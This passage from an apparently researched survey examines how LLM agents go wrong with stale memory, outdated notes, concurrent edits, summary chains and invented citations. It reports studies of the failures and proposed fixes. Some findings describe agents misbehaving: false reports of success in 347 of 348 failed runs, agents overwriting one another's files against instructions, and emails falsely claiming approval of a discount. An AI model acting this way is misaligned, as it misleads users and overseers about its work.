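Three hundred characters is about 50 words, so Patel also tried longer notes. With GPT-4.1-mini and 25 questions, lengthening the history from about 2 sessions to 48 cut accuracy from 68% to 28%. Allowing the notes 24 times as much space left accuracy at 28%, with four answers improving and four getting worse. This suggests space was not the main problem, but 25 questions are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Training may help a little. In a single training run on invented conversations, the small model Qwen2.5-3B improved from 7 to 13 correct answers out of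 78.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "semantic drift" for the gradual distortion of facts through repeated summarising. It proposes checks before an agent rewrites its memory but doesn't measure the effect. Ding and colleagues point out that a summary can lose the exact date or identifier that a later action needs and still do well on general tests of recall. They also describe an experiment in which notes kept an outdated conclusion but not its source. This was worse than having no notes, because the agent was confident and had nothing to check the conclusion against. Saving the source first fixed the problem.

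Notes can also be wrong from the start. In a case from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant's suggestion entered memory as the user's preference, although the user had never accepted it. When the user later asked for another audiobook, all four agents tested followed the supposed preference without checking with the user.

Once a mistake is in an agent's notes, correcting it in conversation may not be enough. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes tests with the model MiniMax-M3 in which users' false claims had entered the notes. Asking the agent to edit its notes worked better than taking the claim back in conversation. Two rounds of editing reduced later failures from 35.3% to 29.9% in one harness and from 36.5% to 30.9% in another. About three-quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes afterwards.

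### Corrections that agents recall but don't follow

An agent can also have the current instruction, acknowledge it and then not act on it. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, studied this with 32 long transcripts of one person's work with coding agents. From the person's corrections they built 19 new tasks with 29 checks, covering matters such as cleaning up files and following a set procedure. They left the relevant correction out of each request and supplied it in other ways. The averages for six models were:

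| What the agent received | Checks satisfied |
|---|---|
| No corrections | 31.6% |
| Corrections retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| All the corrections, as written rules | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules, with checks during the task | 70.1% |

Leaving out the irrelevant rules made no real difference, so a crowded prompt was not the main problem. Some agents repeated the rule in their plan and then finished the work without applying it. Others treated it as less important than completing the task.

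This seems to conflict with Xu and Wu's finding that coding agents followed an outdated instruction file in 90% of their choices. But Xu and Wu's rules applied to the code the agent was writing at that moment, whereas a rule about deleting temporary files matters only after the agent has done what the user asked for. The two studies also used different models.

Zhou and colleagues' system, TellOnce, turns a correction into a rule that states when it applies. Where possible, it also creates an automatic check for the rule and tests that check on invented examples of obeying and breaking the rule before using it. In later tasks, a failed check can block an action or send the work back for revision. The researchers tested TellOnce with simulated users and newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol broke at least one of the user's preferences in 93.0% of rounds with Mem0,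 55.5% with the relevant rules as text, and 39.2% with the full TellOnce system.

Such rules can also go out of date. TellOnce revises them when the user gives new feedback, but removes a requirement only if the user explicitly withdraws it. If the user only implies a change, as in STALE, the check may keep enforcing the old preference. Zhou and colleagues tested rule updates mostly in controlled trials of individual components, and have yet to study users who change their minds repeatedly over a long period.

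## What happens when the source changes without notice?

Information that an agent relies on can change between its sessions without any message, error or log entry. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) introduces such changes with a case like the following. A user asks an agent to pay for dinner through Venmo, a payment app, and gives it the recipient's phone number. The agent looks up the number in the contacts app, finds the matching Venmo account, sends the money and saves the account in its memory notes. Later the number passes to somebody else. When the user next asks for a payment to that number, the agent finds its note, skips the lookup and pays the previous holder, who may by now be a stranger.

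The note was accurate when the agent wrote it. A better search would only retrieve the outdated note more reliably, and a program that checks the memory for contradictions would find none, because the change was never recorded there. The users in STALE hinted at what had changed, but here the agent can find out only by checking the contacts app again.

Many earlier tests gave the agent some notice of the change. Ren and Zhang compare their work with WK-Drift, a benchmark by Banerjee, Moshtaghi and Chadha that pairs tasks from before and after a change. WK-Drift showed that outdated procedures in memory can make agents do worse. But the agents received a description of each change, so the benchmark doesn't test whether they would notice it themselves.

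### StaleWorld's paired worlds

Ren and Zhang's benchmark, StaleWorld, has 787 tasks in a set of simulated apps that includes Venmo, Gmail, Spotify and a phone. Some tasks require the agent to answer a question, such as which song in a library has the most plays. Others require an action, such as paying or texting whoever has a certain phone number.

An agent attempts each task in six separate sessions, and only its memory carries over between them. The researchers run the six sessions in two copies of the same world. In one, the apps' databases are the same at the start of every session. In the other, the researchers change the database after the third session so that the correct answer or recipient is different from then on.

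Comparing results before and after the change would not be enough, because agents with memory also improve with practice. The unchanged world shows how much they would have improved anyway. A method called difference-in-differences subtracts this:

effect = (after − before, changed world) − (after − before, unchanged world).

Suppose an agent succeeds in two of the first three sessions in both worlds. In the last three, it succeeds three times in the unchanged world and once in the changed one. Its success rate rises from 2/3 to 3/3 in the unchanged world and falls from 2/3 to 1/3 in the changed one, so the effect of the change is a loss of 2/3. A before-and-after comparison of the changed world alone would find a loss of only 1/3.

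Most of the tests used Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. On 700 of the tasks, an agent with ordinary retrieved notes succeeded in 83.4% of the last three sessions in the unchanged worlds and 18.4% in the changed ones. An agent without memory succeeded in 72.4% and 68.9%. Memory therefore raised the success rate by 11 percentage points when nothing changed and lowered it by 50 points when something did. A difference-in-differences estimate shows that the change lowered the success rate of the agent with notes by 64.8 points.

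In all 1,260 sessions where this agent had answered the question before the change, it gave the old answer afterwards. On action tasks, it did something irreversible to the wrong target, such as paying the wrong person, in 143 of 849 sessions (16.8%). The agent without memory did so once. The success rate on action tasks doesn't reflect this harm, since it was higher with notes (43.3%) than without them (37.1%). The notes helped the agent finish other tasks within its limit of 15 model calls.

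These figures show what happens once a fact that the task depends on has changed. They don't show how often notes fail in ordinary use, because the researchers always changed such a fact. The agent barely recovered, with a success rate of 14.7% in the first session after the change and 20.3% in the next two.

### How derivation certificates work

Ren and Zhang's remedy is to store each note together with the read-only queries that justified it and the results they returned. They call these queries and results a derivation certificate. For the payment, it works as follows:

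1. After the agent first pays successfully, a program saves the recipient along with the query that looks up the phone number and its result, say contact 17 and that contact's email address.
2. When a similar request arrives, the program confirms that the saved recipient follows from the saved result. If the note names contact 52 but the saved result is contact 17, somebody has corrupted the note, and the program rejects it.
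3. The program runs the query again in the live app. This needs no call to the language model, so it costs only a few database reads.
4. If the result is still contact 17 with the same address, the agent reuses the recipient and makes the new payment. If anything differs, the agent does the whole task again, and the program saves a new certificate if it succeeds.

In general, if the queries are f₁ to fₙ and their saved results are v₁ to vₙ, the agent may reuse the note in the current world W only if

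fⱼ(W) = vⱼ for every j.

A hash of the whole database would also detect the number's change of owner, but it would reject the note whenever anyone edited an unrelated contact. Certificates avoid this by covering only the facts the note is based on. When the researchers changed unrelated records, none of 3,271 checks rejected a valid note.

With certificates, the agent succeeded in 80.7% of the last three sessions in the unchanged worlds and 70.6% in the changed ones, and it acted on the wrong target once. In the changed worlds, it did slightly better than an agent with no memory, and each success cost about a quarter less. A version with perfect detection of outdated notes reached only 71.9%, so better detection could add little. Most of the remaining failures came from agents running out of steps.

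The researchers wrote the checks for these tasks by hand and confirmed before the experiment that every check rejected outdated answers after the planned changes. In the main test, the checks rejected all 537 outdated certificates in the first session after the change. This shows that the system worked as designed, but it is little evidence of how the system would handle unplanned changes.

The other 87 tasks had no handwritten checks, so in one version of the system the model wrote its own. It produced a usable check for 54 of them. After the change, these checks rejected 34 of 37 outdated certificates and missed the other three because they didn't cover everything the result depended on. The agent succeeded in 55.9% of sessions, compared with 55.2% without memory and 36.8% with ordinary notes.

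Ren and Zhang also tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. On 100 tasks in the changed worlds, it succeeded in 9.0% of sessions with ordinary notes and 38.0% with certificates. It still acted on the wrong target 18 times with certificates, about as often as with no memory (19). Certificates prevent errors that come from old notes, but not mistakes the model makes when it redoes a task.

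### Changes that a shortened check misses

Some answers depend on many facts. To confirm which song in a library has the most plays, for example, a program would have to look up every song. For such questions, Ren and Zhang's certificates check only that the library contains the same songs and that the top three still have the same play counts.

Suppose the top three songs have 90, 80 and 70 plays, and the song in fifth place jumps from 40 to 200. The library contains the same songs and the three saved counts are still right, so the check passes and the agent names the wrong song. The researchers made changes of this kind in 18 tasks, and the shortened check missed all 18. A check of every item caught all of them, but it averaged 27.6 queries instead of 8.8. That was still less work than having the model solve the task again.

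Play counts usually rise slowly, so this failure may be rare for songs. The full check is safer for prices and account balances, which can jump in a single update.

Even a full check leaves a short gap before the action. If the phone number changes hands after the program checks it but before the agent pays, the money still goes to the wrong person. StaleWorld doesn't include changes during a session.

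Sometimes the evidence behind a note is no longer available to check. *EA-Graph* (2026) describes a memory for coding agents that links each verified claim to the content that supported it. If that content has changed and the new version is unavailable, the memory marks the claim as unprovable. In the paper's tests, a smaller model was better at judging what it could still prove with this memory than with prose notes or no memory.

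### Whether agents check without being made to

With certificates, a program decides when to check. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, found that larger models often don't make that decision well by themselves. The main experiments used six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model inherited six one-line notes about a business, with links to the records behind them, and could open two of those records before choosing what to do.

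One note contained a warning that a targeted discount had hurt customer retention, and a ban on using it again. A later record had withdrawn the ban. The models opened the record behind this note about one time in five. When the ban was out of date, they still avoided the discount in 116 of 150 cases (77%). Nakayashiki then used one of the two openings to show them the relevant record, and they chose the discount in 145 of 150 cases. In the other five, they recognized that the ban had been withdrawn but preferred another option for unrelated reasons.

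The models were much more likely to check the note if it contained no ban, opening its record in about two-thirds of cases. A firm ban seems to have made the matter look settled. In a further experiment, the models opened the outdated ban's record 17% of the time when they could open two records and 89% of the time when they could open four. Adding the date of the latest source record to each note did not clearly help, but a one-sentence rule to prefer checking notes that state a limit on an option under consideration removed nearly all the errors. But the scenario suits this rule because the banned option was also the tempting one. The rule might be less useful when the outdated note recommends something.

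An agent's memory of how to use a tool can also go out of date. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3, complete a task with a calendar, task list or mail service, then changed one detail of the service and set a similar task. In one case, the calendar's field for participants changed from `attendees` to `guests`. An agent that had used the old field wrote `attendees` again, although the tool's current definition listed `guests`. The calendar accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and saved an event with no participants.

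In some tests, the documentation gave the range of a value, such as a priority from 1 to 4, but not whether 1 or 4 was the highest. Agents with current experience of the service always succeeded. Those with no experience succeeded 63% of the time, often by guessing correctly, and those with outdated experience 23%. Experienced agents rarely consulted the documentation before acting (at most 6% of runs). Even when the documentation was complete, agents with outdated experience failed most tasks, and they reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs.

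Xu and colleagues then tried several remedies on agents with outdated experience:

| What the researchers added | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% |
| Instruction beside the request to read the documentation | 99% | 25% |
| Instruction to read back the saved result and correct it | 91% | 69% |

Announcing that the service had been updated raised success only to 50% with complete documentation, so lack of notice is only part of the problem. Success also depended on where the instruction to read the documentation appeared, and fell to 29% when it was in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context window).

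Reading back the result was the most reliable remedy, though it more than doubled the number of model calls. This read-after-write check would have saved Gupta's files. But it finds the mistake only after the agent has acted, so it suits a calendar event, which the agent can correct, better than a payment.

### When to trust, check or redo

An agent with an old note can trust it, check it or do the work again. The best choice depends on five quantities: the cost r of reusing a note, the cost c of checking it, the cost s of solving the task again, the chance p that the source has changed, and the cost L of acting on an outdated note. Ren and Zhang compare the options by their average cost. In this example, r = 0.5, c = 1, s = 10 and p = 5%:

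| Choice | Average cost | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | r + pL | 0.5 + 0.05L |
| Check, and redo if something changed | c + (1 − p)r + ps | 1 + 0.475 + 0.5 = 1.975 |
| Redo every time | s | 10 |

Checking is cheaper than trusting when

L > s − r + c/p,

which is 29.5 here. In Ren and Zhang's accounting, a database query costs 1 and a call to the model costs 5, plus a charge for the text processed. An error therefore has to cost only as much as about six model calls before a check pays for itself. A payment to the wrong person will usually pass that threshold, while a wrong answer about a favourite song may not.

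The threshold depends heavily on p, the chance that the source has changed. It rises to 109.5 if p is 1% and falls to 11.5 if p is 50%. If changes come at random at a steady rate, p is about 5% for a five-day-old note whose source changes every 100 days on average.

Checking also has to take less effort than redoing the work, which requires c < (1 − p)(s − r), or c below about 9 in the example. This condition can fail when an answer depends on many facts. In a simulation by Ren and Zhang, questions about a single fact took 6.0 units of effort with checks and 11.5 when the agent always redid the work. Questions that combined many facts took 11.5 with either method.

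The calculation assumes that a check catches every change. If it misses one change in ten, the average cost of checking becomes about 1.93 + 0.005L, and redoing the work has the lower average cost once L, the cost of an error, exceeds about 1,600. An agent about to delete a database, like the one at DataTalks.Club, should therefore not rely on a shortened check. The calculation also assumes that redoing the work gives the right answer, but agents without memory failed 31% of the time in StaleWorld's changed worlds.

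An agent with many notes has a further problem, because time spent on checks is time taken from its work. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, propose a way to decide which notes deserve a check. Let q be the probability that a note is outdated, ℓ the loss from using it if it is, and g the benefit from using it if it is still right. The value of settling the question is

min(qℓ, (1 − q)g).

If ℓ and g are both 10, a check is worth 0.5 when q is 5%, 5 when q is 50%, and 0.5 when q is 95%. The agent can keep using a note that is almost certainly right, and stop using one that is almost certainly wrong, without checking either. ERRAND adjusts the value of a check for how often the agent uses the note and how long the answer is likely to stay useful. It triggers a check only if the adjusted value is high enough to justify the number of actions the check takes. It also learns, without extra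 actions, from whatever the agent observes during its ordinary tasks.

Wu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small model, in a simulated world where paths closed and prices changed without notice. When the agent never checked its notes, it succeeded on 85.8% of the steps that relied on a correct note and 6.3% of those that relied on an outdated one. When checks were limited to 12 of every 100 actions, the agent's overall success rate was 71.9% with ERRAND and 61.9% with a policy that checked notes at the first opportunity. Without a limit, that policy used 70.7% of all steps for checks and still did worse than ERRAND had with the limit.

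The advantage was much smaller on the steps where the agent used a note, at 57.8% against 56.0%. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from the agent avoiding outdated notes.

### Expiry times

A simpler rule is to give each copied fact an expiry time, after which the agent must fetch it again. tianpan.co's *The Stale World Model Problem in Long-Running Agents*, a blog post for programmers, suggests expiry times of hours for a user's preferences, minutes for file contents and seconds for live data. These rules of thumb are not based on measurements.

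Ren and Zhang compared expiry times with live checks on 49 tasks. Each task ran for ten sessions, and the relevant facts changed at irregular times:

| Method | Success after a change | Cost per success, all sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Notes never expire | 12.0% | 88.2 |
| Notes expire after 2 sessions | 69.6% | 112.9 |
| Notes expire after 3 sessions | 70.1% | 99.1 |
| Notes expire after 4 sessions | 65.8% | 91.3 |
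| Live checks | 89.1% | 58.9 |

Short expiry times made the agent redo work when nothing relevant had changed, and the agent still missed changes that came soon after a refresh. Live checks were more accurate and cheaper, but some of that advantage came from other features of this version of the system, which also gave the model a list of what had changed and could repeat a saved series of actions without calling the model.

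Expiry times can work well if they match how often the source changes. *ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) simulated a company's software licences, staff, prices and contracts. A program refreshed the agent's copies of licence assignments and staff status daily, prices weekly and contract terms every 30 days. The agent, running on a 550-billion-parameter Nemotron model, then answered 180 questions. *ChurnBench* counted an error as stale only if the answer had been correct at the last refresh.

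One day after the copies were first made, the agent gave 7 stale answers whether the refreshes were on or off. After 28 days, it gave 45 with the refreshes off and 4 with them on. Those 4 all came from prices. The contract terms were 29 days old but caused no errors because contracts rarely changed.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on the refresh interval multiplied by the rate of change. Cho and Garcia-Molina's formula for web pages leads to a similar result. When this product is small, the fraction of time a copy is out of date is about half the product. If a price changes every 35 days on average and its copy is refreshed weekly, the copy would be wrong about 9% of the time. For a contract that changes once a year and is refreshed every 30 days, the figure would be about 4%.

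ChurnBench's better results for scheduled refreshes are compatible with Ren and Zhang's because the two tests handled refreshes differently. In ChurnBench, an ordinary program copied new data in the background, at intervals chosen for each kind of data. In Ren and Zhang's test, one expiry time applied to everything, and the model had to solve the whole task again whenever a note expired.

A schedule also depends on good estimates of how often things change. Wu and colleagues tested a schedule based on published estimates. Its success rate was 68.3% while those estimates held, but only 46.7% once the real rates had moved far enough from them. ERRAND's success rate stayed between 66.5% and 69.7% over the same range.

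### When old and new notes are both in memory

Even after an agent finds the new value, a later search may return the old one if both are still in memory. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured this with 892 real facts that had changed, such as the cyclist Peter Sagan's team. The memory contained both "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and the later "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". A question about his current team names Sagan but neither team, so both sentences match it about equally well. On the 468 facts reserved for testing, a search by similarity ranked an outdated statement first 53% of the time.

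The obvious repair is to put the newer of the two closest matches first. This raised the share of searches with the current statement at the top from 46% to 93%, but it didn't reliably improve the answers. Murshed passed the top five results to two models, with and without the year of each statement:

| Memory method | Qwen2.5-14B, no dates | GLM-4.6, no dates | Qwen2.5-14B, dates | GLM-4.6, dates |
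|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Newer match first | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| Old statement overwritten | 97.9% | 97.4% | 97.9% | 97.0% |

Without dates, the models had no sound way to choose between contradictory statements. Qwen did worse when the newer statement came first and better when Murshed reversed the order, so it was partly responding to position. Including the year solved most of the problem with almost no overhead, but a date helps only when the memory already contains the new statement. A date on the Venmo note would show how old the note was, but not that the number had a new owner.

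Overwriting the old statement worked even without dates, but the program has to recognise that two statements are about the same fact. The version in the table did this by matching full names. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard, the share of searches that returned the current statement first fell from 97% to 17%. Matching similar spellings, both when saving and when searching, raised it to 83%. Overwriting can also destroy good information. In one system, a small model decided which old entries to delete, and the search results no longer contained any version of 13% of the facts.

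Like StateMem, the memory system Graphiti keeps old statements and marks them as no longer valid, but its default search ignores the marks. When Murshed tested Graphiti on 150 facts, the default search put the current statement first for 35% of questions. This rose to 83% when Murshed made the search prefer statements still marked as valid.

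## How do versions diverge when agents and people share a record?

Suppose the owner of the online shop and an agent are both working on the settings file, which lists the mug at $12 and sets the free-shipping minimum at $50.

- **10:00** The agent reads the file.
- **10:01** The owner raises the mug to $14 and saves the file.
- **10:03** The agent, whose task is to lower the minimum to $40, saves its own version of the whole file, with the new minimum and the mug at $12.

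The owner's edit is gone, and nobody saw an error message. Database engineers call this a lost update. Either change would have been fine on its own. The $12 price began as a stale copy in the agent's context window but is now in the authoritative source, so an agent that rereads the file before answering a customer will still quote the wrong price.

### Checking the version before writing

The usual protection against overwriting someone else's edit is a version number that rises with every save. Suppose the agent reads version 7 and the owner then saves version 8. When the agent tries to save, it must state that it is replacing version 7, and the system refuses because the current version is 8. The system has to compare the numbers and save the file in a single step, or another edit could be saved between the comparison and the agent's save.

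The agent must then read version 8 and work out its change again. AWS's *Consistency is the new latency* describes a refusal of this kind in Amazon's DynamoDB database as a signal to "re-read the current state and reconsider its decision". Sending the old text again with the new version number would erase the owner's edit. The right change may also be different. If the agent's task had been to add a sale price 25% below the normal one, the correct sale price would have risen from $9 to $10.50.

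A lock, like the one Terraform offers for its state file, reserves the record before the agent reads it, which avoids wasted work. But a model can take minutes to decide on an edit while everyone else waits. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) recommends locks where repeating a model's work is worse than keeping other agents away from the record.

### Which coding agents refuse an outdated edit

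Claude Code blocks some edits based on an outdated copy of a file, but not all. According to Anthropic's tool documentation, the edit tool will still edit a file that has changed since Claude read it, as long as the text to replace appears exactly once in the current version and Claude Code can read the file without asking permission. Otherwise, Claude has to read the file again. finisky describes an earlier design that compared the time the file was last modified with the time it was last read.

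In the shop, the current rule works well for the free-shipping minimum. The line with the 50 is unchanged, so the edit goes through and the $14 stays in the file. The rule works less well for the sale price, because the agent could insert $9 without touching the line it calculated that price from. The tool notifies Claude that the file contains other changes only after Claude has made the edit.

Replacing a whole file carries more risk. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models must read an existing file before overwriting it. Newer models can usually overwrite a file they haven't read in that session. When they do, there is no earlier reading to compare with the current version.

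One change to the code editor Zed, *assistant edit tool*, warned the model by listing files that had changed since it last read them. A later change, *Fix stale edits (#42895)*, made the agent's edit fail if the file had changed. A small open-source agent documented in *agent-code-lib 0.9.5* also rejects edits, based on the file's modification time. Saving a file updates that time even if its contents stay the same, so this check can block a harmless edit.

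All these checks are part of the editing tools, so an agent that changes a file with a shell command bypasses them. Systems that try to track everything an agent reads have a similar gap. *CoAgent* (2026) cites S-Bus, which reconstructed agents' reads from network traffic and missed 74% of them on a set of programming tasks.

### Checking everything the agent has read

In Rapoport's test, Claude Code's guard missed an outdated login setting that an agent copied into a new file, because it checked only that file. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, describe a system called STORM that checks the other files too. If S is the set of files an agent has read, STORM accepts a write only if

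version when read = current version, for every file in S.

STORM would have refused the new settings file, because the one it was based on had changed. When STORM refuses a write, it sends the agent the file's current content, a comparison with the version the agent read, and a list of other files that are out of date. It also briefly reserves the file for that agent, so that two agents can't keep invalidating each other's work. But if an agent has read 40 files, an irrelevant change to one of them can cause STORM to refuse the agent's write.

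Liu and colleagues tested STORM on 16 Python libraries with most of the code removed and the tests left in place. A manager agent divided the work among up to four others. They either shared one folder under STORM or worked in separate folders and merged the results. The table shows the average share of each library's tests that passed:

| Model | One agent | Separate folders | Shared folder with STORM |
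|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% | 44.0% | 63.2% |

STORM beat separate folders with all three models, but a single agent beat STORM with two of them. STORM came first with all three when every test counted equally, which gives large libraries more weight. With Sonnet 4.6, agents that were only told to stay out of one another's files scored 65.4%, and Liu and colleagues report that they often ignored this instruction and overwrote each other's work. This suggests that enforcement matters. However, STORM's agents also left comments explaining their edits, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the comments from that of the version check.

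### Merging edits automatically

A conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT, accepts every edit and combines them. Participants send small operations, such as inserting one character after another, instead of whole files. Each character has its own identifier, and a fixed rule sets the order of insertions at the same place, so all copies end up with the same text whatever order the operations arrive in. In the opening example, the new price and the new minimum would both survive, as long as the agent's software sent only the change to the minimum.

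Suppose the owner changes the mug's price from $12 to $14 while the agent changes it to $13. Both delete the 2, and the CRDT keeps both new digits, so every copy lists the same wrong price, either $134 or $143. A program could instead treat the price as a single value and keep only the latest change, but then one of the edits would disappear, as in a lost update.

CRDTs merge text without regard to its meaning. In *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025), up to five agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote small web applications in a shared document. There were no merge failures in 600 runs, but the design guarantees this, and agents worked in parallel in only half of the runs. An inspection of 60 runs found conflicts of meaning, such as duplicate declarations or mismatched data types. Pugachev reports a rate of roughly 5–10%, but also gives 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. Those two figures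 can't average to 5–10%, so the inspection doesn't establish how often such conflicts happen.

Agents can avoid some conflicts by announcing what they are working on. In *AgentRoom*, Cho and Lee (2026) gave coding agents a shared CRDT folder and tools for claiming files, reporting their status and messaging one another. They conclude that this coordination matters more than the merging or the parallel work. This is plausible because two agents that never edit the same function have little to merge. But when the alternatives had equal computing resources, the evidence that coordination works better than simply merging parallel work was one favourable comparison, scored by a model.

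### Branches and separate folders

Programmers often make a second version on purpose. In git, a branch is a separate line of changes, and a worktree is an extra folder where someone can edit one branch without disturbing another. Claude Code has a tool that creates a worktree and moves the agent into it.

A branch, unlike an ordinary shadow copy, has a recorded starting point, which helps git reconcile it later. Suppose the mug cost $12 when the agent's branch began and the main version has since changed to $14. If the branch still has $12, only the main version has changed, so git treats the branch's price as stale and keeps $14. If the branch has $13, both sides have changed the line, so git reports a conflict for a person or an agent to resolve. Without the starting point, git would have only two different prices to compare.

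Git compares lines of text, so it misses conflicts between changes to different lines. For example, one agent changes the shipping function to expect cents instead of dollars. On another branch, an agent adds a new page that calls the function with dollars. Each branch works on its own, and git merges them without reporting a conflict, but the function now treats a $60 order from the new page as 60 cents. Running the tests again after the merge can catch this if one of them covers the new page.

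Such conflicts are more likely when files depend heavily on one another. In the STORM experiment with Sonnet 4.6, agents in separate folders passed 36.3% of tests on the most interdependent libraries, compared with 70.9% for agents sharing a folder. On the least interdependent libraries, they passed 82.1% and 97.7%, respectively. In the jinja library, agents in separate folders discovered a conflict around a shared file only at the merge, and one had to redo its work. In the STORM run, the manager had given that file and a closely related one to the same agent, so the better result in this case came from dividing the work well rather than from STORM catching a conflict.

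### Databases that lag behind

Large databases often keep replicas, which are copies on other servers that receive each change after a short delay. In an invented example from AWS, an agent sets a product's stock to 500 in the eastern United States. The replica in Mumbai is two seconds behind, so a second agent there reads the old value, 0, and halts the sale.

The replica updates two seconds later, but the sale stays halted. If the second agent also saves "sold out" in its memory notes, that copy has no link to the database and can last for months.

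One remedy is to delay reads. Amazon's Aurora database has a setting that delays a read until the replica has received the agent's own earlier writes. That wouldn't help in the Mumbai case, because a different agent made the change. A stricter setting waits until the replica has caught up to the moment the read began, which slows every read. Version checks can also accept an outdated write if the database compares version numbers against the lagging replica.

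### Chains of agents that pass summaries along

A version check that runs when an agent saves to the shared record can miss outdated information in a chain, where each agent writes its own document based on the previous agent's. In tests with GPT-4o described in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, one agent wrote a support ticket, a second read it and passed on an assessment, and the first then revised the ticket. The second agent had saved nothing to the shared record, so the check never ran and the outdated assessment continued down the chain. This happened in 3 of 100 sessions.

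Information can also change as it is passed on, even when the original stays the same. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested this with an invented negotiation over an 18% discount. In a meeting, a finance manager said they were personally leaning towards supporting the discount. Only the pricing committee could approve it, and nobody had asked the committee.

Six agents handled the case. Only the first read the meeting transcript, and it wrote a summary. Others used the summary to update the customer record, prepare a sales forecast and draft an email to the customer. A sales agent decided whether to send, edit or hold the email, and a sixth agent answered questions about approval. The customer record made the problem worse because none of the four possible values in its status field meant "one manager likes the idea".

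Ma and colleagues ran the case 150 times, using ten models and five versions of the process. The agents sent an email in 100 runs, and in 38 of those they misstated whether the discount had approval or whether anyone had applied for it. The number of wrong emails ranged from 1 in 15 runs with Grok 4.3 to 9 in 15 with DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the newer models, sent 2.

Of the 146 first summaries that a model judge assessed, 137 (93.8%) left out how tentative the manager's view was. Only three summaries misstated whether anyone had made a decision, but 43 of the 150 customer records, the next document in the chain, did. At any stage, at most 3.3% of documents got the size or scope of the discount wrong, so checking only the 18% figure would not have revealed the more common errors.

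The agents also tended to resolve doubts in favor of approval. In 50 runs, an agent had to combine the customer record and the summary when the two disagreed. It chose the version with the stronger commitment in 41 and the weaker one in nine, and never pointed out the contradiction.

Later agents caught many of the errors. The judge found signs of a changed meaning in 96 runs, and in 60 of these the error didn't reach the customer. The sales agent, at the end of the chain, stopped it in most of those 60 runs (35), and the agent drafting the email stopped it in 16.

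The five versions of the process, with 30 runs each, gave these results:

| Process | Emails sent | Wrong emails |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with the sales quarter ending in 18 days | 21 | 9 |
| No time pressure | 13 | 5 |
| Extra fields in the customer record | 25 | 12 |
| Preference for the weaker commitment when documents disagree | 21 | 5 |
| Automatic question to the approver | 20 | 7 |

Removing the time pressure reduced wrong emails mainly because the agents sent fewer emails. The preference for the weaker commitment looks more useful, since the agents sent as many emails as before, but a difference of four could be due to chance. The extra fields, meant to make the record more precise, may have done harm. Agents contacted the approver least often in that version, and Ma and colleagues suggest that the agents took completed fields as a sign of a completed review. The automatic question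 nearly always reached the approver, but agents didn't always use the answer to correct documents they had already written.

These rates come from one scenario built to make this error possible, so they don't show how often it happens in real companies.

### What a link to the original would fix

None of the five versions gave later agents a link to the transcript. With a link, they could recover details that the first summary left out, including the manager's hesitation. They would probably also make fewer false claims of approval, since the agent that read the transcript rarely made one. But that agent nearly always dropped the hedge, so having the original doesn't ensure that an agent will pass on its meaning. An agent updating the customer record would also still have to choose one of four unsuitable values.

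Later agents would also need permission to read the transcript, and they would have to open the link, which the models in Nakayashiki's experiments often failed to do.

A link to a summary helps less. *Structured State Management for Agentic Data Pipelines* (Asthana, DeLuca and Patel, 2026) describes a chain in which agents fetch earlier results from a shared store, and a program checks each result's format before saving it. The design reduced the work of repeating failed steps, but a format check accepts "approved" whether or not it is true. If the stored result is a summary that omits the original's hedge, every agent that fetches it gets the same incomplete account.

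The transcript also can't show whether the committee approved the discount the next day. For that, the agents need the current version of the committee's own record of its decision. Ma and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after they strengthened the sales agent's final check and ran the case 20 more times with GPT-5.6 Sol. Three emails were still wrong. The causes included outdated summaries that overwrote a later, genuine approval, much as the agent in the shop overwrote the owner's new price. A program could copy the sentence about approval directly from the committee's record just before sending the email, so that agents don't have to pass the status to one another.

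## Why do models invent references they could look up?

A reference to a scientific paper is a copy of a catalogue record. The publisher deposits the authors, title, journal, year, page numbers and a permanent identifier, usually a DOI, with a service such as Crossref, and the reference should match that record. An agent with a search tool can fetch the record and copy it. It can also write the reference from what the model learned in training, and the reader can't tell which it did.

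In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for papers on RFM analysis, a way of ranking customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. One answer was a nonexistent paper, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others, with a journal, volume and page numbers. Niimi traced some of the author names to one real study, the start of the title to another and the journal to a third. The model made up the rest of the title and the volume and page numbers.

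Models can also give an identifier that belongs to a different paper. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gave the exact title of a study on cardiovascular fat tissue but the identifier of a paper on orthodontics.

### How a model composes a reference

A language model writes one token at a time, based on what tends to follow the text so far. The probability it assigns to a whole reference is

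p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × …,

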